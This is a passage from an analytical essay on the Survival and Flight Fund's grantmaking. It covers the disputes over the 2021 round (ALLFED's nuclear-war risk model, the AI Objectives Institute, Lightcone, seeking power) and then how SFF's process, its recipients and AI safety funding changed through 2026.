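David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied that it wasn't an error. He had relied on *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the events that must happen together to cause it. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor leads operators to hold a conference. If a second type of sensor confirms the warning, they hold another.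 If the officers are then highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to fire. The annual risk depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely each one is to get through every stage.

Some of those stages have never been passed, so nobody can estimate their probability just by counting past cases. Denkenberger explained that the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on each occasion when the event could have happened and didn't. After *n* such occasions the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so ten alarms without a launch would give one in twelve. He argued that the estimate already accounted for the history of peace, and that using that history to lower it again would count the same evidence twice.

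This answers a complaint about the past, but the researcher Lukas Finnveden read Mowshowitz as complaining about the future. He gave an example. Suppose you think it equally likely that the annual risk of nuclear war is 20% or 1%. Your estimate for next year is the average, 10.5%. If you hold that constant for ten years, the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 67%.

But the risk isn't 10.5% in either case. If it's 20%, the chance of war within ten years is 89%, and if it's 1%, the chance is just under 10%. The right answer is the average of those two, about 49%. (Finnveden's comment gives 0.45, apparently because a misplaced bracket removes the contribution of the 1% case.)

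The constant rate goes wrong because it ignores what you would learn on the way. A peaceful decade is much more likely if the risk is 1%, so your estimate should fall as the years pass:

| Peaceful years so far | Chance that the annual risk is 20% | Estimated risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.3% |

Mowshowitz was right about the mathematics, but the mistake may not have mattered much. Finnveden noted that the effect is large only when the possible risks are large, and that the world had already been through many peaceful decades by 2021.

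ALLFED's own figures suggest a modest effect. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares work on foods that need little sunlight with work on AGI safety. In one version of its model, the annual probability of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia ranges from 0.006% to 2%. As a rough check, if those two ends are equally likely, averaging the annual rates first gives a 40% chance of war over fifty years. The correct method, averaging the fifty-year chances at each rate, gives 32%. Using the constant average would therefore overstate the benefit of preparing by about a quarter.

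Other inputs are far less certain. In the same version, such a war could destroy anywhere from 1% to 90% of humanity's long-term potential. Denkenberger could therefore fairly say that his conclusion didn't depend on the disputed number. To reverse it, he and his colleagues had to set the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. But such wide ranges are also a reason not to rely on the headline result, 86% confidence that food research beats AGI safety even after $100 million of spending. Denkenberger and his colleagues themselves warned that uncertainty about the model greatly reduced their overall confidence.

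Mowshowitz had penalized ALLFED only moderately. His own rough calculation showed that it was a good investment without relying on its numbers. He also blamed the EA world for asking every charity to produce the largest impact figure it could, and he expected to find equally bad errors in analyses by large EA funders. He suspected that if ALLFED had corrected the figure, someone would have objected that it had admitted inflating its impact.

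After the account appeared, Mowshowitz and Denkenberger spent several hours on the phone. By March 2022 ALLFED had changed its model to let the annual probability fall in future years, which was Finnveden's point. It had also lowered the starting figure to reflect the years without war since the fault tree's data ended, so Denkenberger's double-counting defence had been only partly right. Denkenberger chose not to offset these cuts by adding deliberate war or a conflict involving China, and food research still looked competitive with AGI safety. Mowshowitz was satisfied, and concluded that ALLFED hadn't fixed the error sooner because it hadn't understood it.

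### The AI Objectives Institute

The AI Objectives Institute was the only funded group Mowshowitz called an active negative, and the one whose endorsement he would have vetoed. He accepted that some of its research, on getting AI to do what people want, was worthwhile, but he objected that it wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He thought nobody should do that with any agenda, and he strongly disliked this one. Other recommenders worried more that AI safety would become associated with such politics.

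The computer scientist Wei Dai couldn't see why the grant was clearly harmful, though it didn't look like a great use of money to him. The democratic aim had not stood out when he read the institute's website. He had also lost time finding out what the institute was, because Mowshowitz makes a point of not linking to things he considers bad. Dai suggested that Mowshowitz could at least paste in a description.

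A co-founder of the institute then replied that it was trying hard not to have a political agenda and wanted advice from people with different politics. The co-founder conceded that its first publications had overemphasised the idea that markets sometimes produce bad outcomes because they optimise for an incomplete goal, but said this was no reason to dismantle markets. Taxes, regulations and product labels can also misfire when people learn to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose. The institute saw a close analogy with AI systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, and wanted to reduce both kinds of failure.

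Mowshowitz agreed to talk, but said that if the institute had no agenda, its communications were highly misleading. Another reader thought the phrase "transformation of capitalism" would make people suspect a hidden agenda, whatever the authors intended.

Dai then pointed out that a market is a group of people trading for their own reasons, with no source code in which somebody could set an objective. He said it goes wrong when the traders' incentives keep them from an outcome that would be better for everyone. He also asked how the institute's approach compared with the large economic literature on market and government failure.

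A partial answer is that, under ideal conditions, economists can describe a competitive market as if it maximised a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with pollution as a harm missing from the sum. But nobody can edit that sum directly. A government can only change what individuals gain or lose and see how they respond, so the analogy with an AI's goal is loose where the institute would want to use it.

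Dai's scepticism about the research seems better supported than Mowshowitz's charge of harm. Mowshowitz quoted nothing from the institute to show that it wanted to impose its politics, and its co-founder denied that it did.

### Money, power and people like us

Mowshowitz objected most broadly to projects that seek influence or money in order to do good later. He thought people should be deeply sceptical when they conclude that the best way to do good is to give people like themselves more money or power, and only somewhat less sceptical when they conclude that it is to create more people like themselves. People have obvious selfish reasons to reach such conclusions, whether or not they notice them. A group that pursues power also tends to become like every other group that does. He feared that if EA funds mostly give to other EA funds that exist to expand EA, the whole thing may be "a giant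 circle of nothing".

He thought Alpenglow was about the best case for this kind of work, with good evidence that it was getting useful people heard in the British government. He still thought the grant was too large, because other donors could have paid more of the cost. Later figures fit that complaint. By June 2022, Alpenglow had received over $2.8 million through SFF and $100,000 from EA Funds, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

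He had a strong aversion to regranting as well. The case for it was that a smaller fund can find and evaluate people whom SFF's recommenders have no time for. He saw some clear successes at the Long-Term Future Fund, such as its support for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and most of its choices seemed reasonable to him. (On reflection that worried him, in case the fund was aiming to seem reasonable.)

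The fund's records support both the argument and the worry. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covers 18 grants worth $982,469. One grant, of $1,571, sent someone to a two-week summer school and was too small to justify an afternoon of an SFF recommender's time. But $177,000 went to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as a separate charity, and $150,000 went to a researcher visiting the Center for Human-Compatible AI. SFF directly supported work at both places a few months later. A third of the money in the report therefore went to places that SFF's recommenders could find for themselves, though there is nothing improper in that.

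Mowshowitz was harder on the EA Infrastructure Fund, whose grant he called overkill and "a kind of giving up". One of his own questions in a meeting had clarified the case for the grant to another recommender, who then funded it at that level. Mowshowitz admitted, though, that he might be wrong. He liked the idea of funding individuals and thought that Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, might be very good at finding them.

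He had no such doubts about two applicants who wanted money to raise more money. One planned to persuade company founders to pledge part of their wealth, and the other planned to approach heirs. He called both plans pyramid schemes and expected the people running them to end up seeking influence over the rich mainly for their own benefit. Neither got a grant, but it troubled him that the group seemed to have rejected them because the expected return was too low, not because the idea was repellent.

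The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen was more sympathetic to making money first. Many entrepreneurs he knew had done so because nobody would otherwise listen to them or fund them, and Elon Musk might never have got backing for SpaceX without his earlier, less ambitious companies. Gooen wished more people would work on important problems directly, but he thought EA had very little idea what was useful and that finding out was harder than it sounded.

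Mowshowitz answered that founding a company that provides something valuable is already doing good, and he called Amazon the best charity in the world. He objected to organisations that only extract money, and to the belief that people keep their original aims through a long pursuit of wealth. He was optimistic about one person who had set out to earn in order to give, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, because Bankman-Fried had got rich quickly and by being right. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 and a jury later convicted him of fraud, which if anything supports Mowshowitz's general argument.

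A reader called Mauricio tried to reconstruct the argument and remained sceptical. He said that seeking power would be much less valuable if power did little to solve the main problems, but in that case he would have expected Mowshowitz to stress the small benefits rather than the costs. Mowshowitz replied that the costs and benefits are connected. People who pursue power change their habits, their friends and their sense of what is normal, and once they have power they must spend effort protecting it, so they can do less with it than they had planned. He took Mauricio to believe that a careful group could avoid these problems. Mowshowitz thought a group could at best reduce them, and could lose its values long before it committed fully to seeking power.

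That is the real disagreement, and neither had much evidence to settle it. Mowshowitz was offering a prior, which is reasonable to apply to people who ask for money to gain influence. But it can't show that a particular grant was bad, and he let specific evidence outweigh it in Alpenglow's case.

### Lightcone

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether Mowshowitz had applied the same scepticism to Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone planned to give people doing important work, mostly on AI safety, an office with free meals, practical help and interesting company. Mowshowitz wanted it to expand this plan because he had seen many projects fail for lack of such small things. Shah thought this looked very much like building and funding a community of people like oneself. He guessed that Mowshowitz would say he had enough evidence about Lightcone to overcome his usual doubts.

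Shah also quoted a passage about handing people a credit card and telling them to stop worrying about money. Mowshowitz had ruled this out except in a few special cases, because he thought it too likely to corrupt everyone involved, so that part of the objection fails. The objection is stronger against the offices and meals. He favoured them as long as Lightcone chose sensibly who got them, but the founders of any such community would promise to choose sensibly. Another reader compared the plan to old-fashioned tenure at Oxford and Cambridge, where academics had lifelong rooms, free food and no duties. Some of them wrote books, but others did little or nothing for the rest of their lives.

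Mowshowitz wrote that Lightcone's plan was partly to make life better for a class of people he more or less belonged to, and that he probably shouldn't be deciding whether to fund it. He also wrote often on LessWrong, and Raymond Arnold of the Lightcone team was a close friend. He had earlier been unsure about his recusal, but by the end of the account he thought it was right. He believed he would have funded Lightcone as a complete outsider, but said he couldn't be confident of that and told readers not to treat him as objective.

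Habryka had closer ties to two of the round's five largest recipients. He ran Lightcone and co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report with Bergal and colleagues. Neither Mowshowitz nor SFF recorded whether the group treated these ties as conflicts of interest.

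## Later rounds and the test of the 2021 judgements, 2022 to 2026

Mowshowitz blamed cryptocurrency for the surplus he called Too Much Money, but his December 2021 comments were optimistic about Sam Bankman-Fried, the most prominent crypto donor. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund to support many of the same causes as SFF. When his exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

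Groups that had already received their money were also at risk. Mowshowitz recounted in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure. The suit made it very difficult for Lightcone to raise money until the two sides settled, and the settlement was expensive.

### The end of the surplus

SFF's giving did not collapse when FTX did. The figures below are totals of the rounds in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the 2025 figure, which is from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

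| Year | Total | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked SFF to count |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $4.1 million for a special round on hardware safeguards for AI |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $9.7 million that depends on other donors giving too |

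SFF did not have less to give. Mowshowitz attributes any disappearance of the surplus to there being more worth funding. When he returned as a recommender in 2024, he found "an embarrassment of riches": more than twice as many applications as in 2021, of consistently higher quality, nearly all from organisations that wanted to grow. He served again in 2025 and wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were even more good applications that year and that many applicants were outgrowing what the round could support.

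SFF's figures are consistent with his account. The 2024 round gave out $19.9 million against an estimate of $5–15 million, and the 2025 round $34.9 million against $10–20 million. Even the 2025 total wasn't enough, and SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed recommendations for other donors that went beyond what Tallinn had provided. In 2021, by contrast, each recommender acting alone would have sent money back.

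The growth in applications may be partly due to SFF holding fewer rounds. It held two in 2021 but only one in 2024, apart from the special round on hardware, so the 2024 recommenders may have seen a whole year's applicants at once. But the number of successful applicants also grew, from 44 across the two rounds of 2021, counting repeats, to 80 in the main 2024 round.

FTX's collapse may have helped bring better applicants to SFF. Mowshowitz had guessed in 2021 that the organisations he most wanted to fund hadn't applied because they didn't need the money. Some of them would have needed it after losing a large donor.

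His earlier point that applicants gain by asking for a lot is a reason for caution. In both later guides he observed that everyone seemed eager to double their headcount, as one would expect if applicants had learned to ask for more. He tried to allow for this by listing an organisation as needing more than $2 million only if he was confident it could use the money.

None of this shows that he was wrong about 2021. If he was right, the recommenders should have held back more of the money, because SFF would have found better uses for it three years later.

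### Changes to the process

Several changes since 2021 bear on Mowshowitz's complaints, though the complaints may not have prompted them. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen and given a budget, are now usually the first to judge an application. They can make Speculation Grants without waiting for a round to finish, which takes six to eight months. Most organisations receive their Speculation Grant within a month of approval. SFF uses what it calls "impact futures" to give larger budgets to speculators whose early grants the recommenders later rate highly.

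These grants have also become the usual way into the main round. According to SFF, an applicant needs one to be sure the recommenders will consider its application, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can still add an applicant directly, but they rarely do.

This saves the recommenders from reading every application, but it isn't the research help Mowshowitz wanted. It may also strengthen the advantage of being known to insiders, since an applicant must now interest a speculator before any recommender reads the application. Speculators can also be far more enthusiastic than the recommenders. In 2024 a lab at the Australian National University received $480,000 in Speculation Grants, and the recommenders later thought it should get $32,000. That difference accounts for more than half of the $850,000 by which Speculation Grants exceeded the recommenders'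 figures that year.

Time was still short. Mowshowitz wrote in both guides that he had put in far more hours than SFF required and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applicants. He again relied heavily on rules of thumb.

In 2024 SFF also added the averaged recommender that Habryka has described, calling it the "Synthetic Mean Recommender" (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). For 2025, SFF specified that it weights the curves to give each recommender equal influence, which deals with the lack of a common scale.

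The simulated recommender comes fairly close to Mowshowitz's proposal to fund shared favourites first. In 2025 the AI safety group FAR AI received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average. FAR AI was the kind of applicant the 2021 process could neglect. Averaging also weakens the incentive to hide enthusiasm, since one false low score among twelve doesn't change the average much.

But the average directed only 9% of the money in 2024 and 10% in 2025. It gives broadly popular applicants a bonus but doesn't stop a lone enthusiastic recommender from backing an unpopular one. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which had given Mowshowitz trouble in 2021, received $119,000 even though two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received $667,000, including $108,000 directed by the average, even though two recommenders publicly disowned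 that grant too.

### The tracks

SFF doubled the number of recommenders to twelve in 2024 and divided them into three tracks. Six served on the Main Track. Three served on the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways AI could help people with little power, and three on the Freedom Track, which focuses on the risk of AI concentrating authority in too few hands. Mowshowitz was on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025.

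The tracks brought in some applicants from outside SFF's usual circle. In 2024 the Fairness Track alone funded researchers at Brown, Berkeley and Vanderbilt. But the track's share of the round fell from 12% to 5%.

The Freedom Track went the other way. SFF expected it to direct $2–4 million in 2025, and it directed $14 million:

| Track, 2025 | Recommenders | Money directed | Average per recommender |
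|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $14.0 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender therefore directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness Track recommender, whereas the largest gap between individuals in late 2021 had been about two to one. SFF noted that recommenders had often crossed track boundaries, and the grants confirm this. Applications that targeted freedom alone received only $1.1 million, while the Freedom Track's largest grant, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. SFF doesn't break down the track's figures by person, so Mowshowitz's share is unknown.

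Another change in 2025 probably contributed to the gap. SFF began to offer Matching Pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give, and the algorithm favoured applicants who agreed to take their money in this form. The institute took $1.39 million of its total that way. Matching addresses Mowshowitz's fear of losing smaller donors. It also gives applicants a new way to improve their chances without improving their work, though it brings in extra money if the other donors wouldn't have given anyway.

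For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate "theme rounds" on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million and its own expert recommenders. The theme rounds are a version of the specialisation Habryka had argued for, although the main round's recommenders can still evaluate everything in that round. SFF now holds late applications until the next round, a rule under which the Topos Institute, which applied late in 2021, would have missed that year's round. SFF expected to announce the main results in September 2026 and the theme results by the end of November. It isn't clear whether Mowshowitz served again as a recommender.

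Lightcone now also uses the method outside SFF, on a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Funders there can see nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving. If one funder is giving $3 million in the round and another $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. This is fairer than leaving the less strategic funder to pay, but a funder can still save money by pretending not to want the project. Lightcone concedes that the algorithm isn't perfect but considers it good enough.

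The platform tries to address the shortage of time by paying evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so someone who directs $4 million earns $80,000. This should lead to more careful work than Mowshowitz could offer in 2021, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell funders what they want to hear.

### What became of the 2021 recipients

Nine of the 17 recipients from late 2021 appear again on SFF's main lists for 2024 or 2025:

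| Recipient | Late 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | – | $200,000 |
| ALLFED | $979,000 | $113,000 | $30,000 |
| Alpenglow (now Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | $885,000 | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 | – | $756,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $485,000 | $538,000 | – |
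| Topos Institute | $450,000 | $213,000 | $220,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $130,000 | – | $200,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | – | $66,000 |

The other eight, including New Science, Ought and both EA regranting funds, had received 41% of the money in 2021. They may not have applied, so their absence doesn't mean that recommenders had turned against them.

Further grants reflect what a later group of recommenders thought, so they don't prove good work either. In two of these rounds, that group included Mowshowitz. However, SFF published the amounts by track, so readers can see whether people on other tracks shared his opinions.

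In Lightcone's case they did. Mowshowitz called it his top pick in any category in 2025, while disclosing that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation and had known everyone involved for a long time. But the support didn't depend on him, since the Main Track supplied $1,245,000 of Lightcone's 2025 grant and the Freedom Track only $26,000.

Lightcone's work has changed, however. In March 2023 it closed the offices that Rohin Shah had questioned. It now runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that hosts conferences and visiting researchers. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it told donors that it needed more support from the wider community than in any previous year. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders thought Lightcone was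 highly effective. He thought it would be a major mistake to let either LessWrong or Lighthaven close.

His enthusiasm for Topos found less support. The Freedom Track supplied all of its 2024 grant and $211,000 of the $220,000 in 2025. The Main Track's only contribution was $7,000 in 2025. The grants don't show whether Mowshowitz and his two colleagues saw something that the others missed or were too generous.

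ALLFED's decline is the steepest in the table. This is more likely because AI displaced other causes than because of the dispute over ALLFED's nuclear war estimate, since ALLFED corrected its model in 2022. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of that year's $34.3 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, which left less than $3 million for everything else.

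The AI Objectives Institute received a larger grant in 2024 than the one Mowshowitz would have vetoed in 2021. The Fairness Track recommended $419,000 of it and the average recommender the rest, while the Main and Freedom Tracks recommended nothing. The grant has no asterisk to mark an objection, so Mowshowitz evidently chose not to register one. His view may have softened, or he may not have thought an objection worth the trouble.

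Elicit, the research assistant Ought had built from language models, became a separate company in 2023. By late 2026 Ought had gone from receiving grants to sponsoring an Epistemics Fund, which takes applications through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. These changes don't resolve Mowshowitz's worry about tools like Elicit.

The recipients' formal ties to effective altruism have almost vanished. Charities with "effective altruism" in their names received half of the money in late 2021, 3% in 2024 and 0.3% in 2025. These figures exaggerate the change, because some groups that such charities hosted have moved to other hosts or become charities themselves. Adding back the three surviving groups that had such a host in 2021 still leaves the 2025 share under 5%. The absence of the two EA regranting funds accounts for much of the difference.

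### Mowshowitz's later advice, and the next surplus

Mowshowitz still thought in 2024 and 2025 that regranting organisations were "clearly wrong choices from within SFF", though reasonable ones for small donors without time to do research. He also gave low priority to training programmes and other work that builds up the field, because there was so much direct work to fund. In 2021 he had described two plans to raise money from the rich as pyramid schemes, but in 2024 he listed Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and said only that this kind of work made him nervous.

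Mowshowitz had moved further on trusting individuals. In 2021 he thought telling people to stop worrying about money would corrupt nearly everyone involved. By 2025 he recommended giving people who have proved themselves unconditional grants large enough that they needn't worry about reasonable expenses. He lives on such support from anonymous donors and says it has let him write without having to justify his work. He hasn't reversed his position, since he would still restrict these grants to people the donor is confident about, but he now sees the exceptions more as an opportunity than a danger.

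He also argued that donors who ask only what one more dollar would do reward organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk. Suppose a charity has one excellent programme and one mediocre one, and enough money for only one of them. Another dollar will look more valuable if the charity funds the mediocre programme and lets the excellent one face closure, because that dollar would then help save the excellent one. The objection applies to SFF's own method, since the S-process relies on estimates of this kind. Mowshowitz proposed that donors reward past successes as well, much as some recommenders had wanted to do for ALLFED in 2021.

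Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, gave a shorter update on his top picks because he hadn't had time to produce a new edition of his guide. By then the field was expecting another large influx of money. He had already noted in 2025 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to sell their shares and give away much of the proceeds, which made him more open to expanding the pool of organisations. He urged these new donors to compare notes with people they trusted instead of leaving the decision to large institutions, and warned that fundraisers would target them. He wrote that Tallinn had created SFF largely to be able to tell people honestly that the decisions weren't his to make.

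Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on the AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. The new money would make AI safety funding dependent on AI shares, much as part of it had depended on cryptocurrency in 2021. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that existing donors, including Tallinn, were already heavily exposed, and asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that the loss might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.
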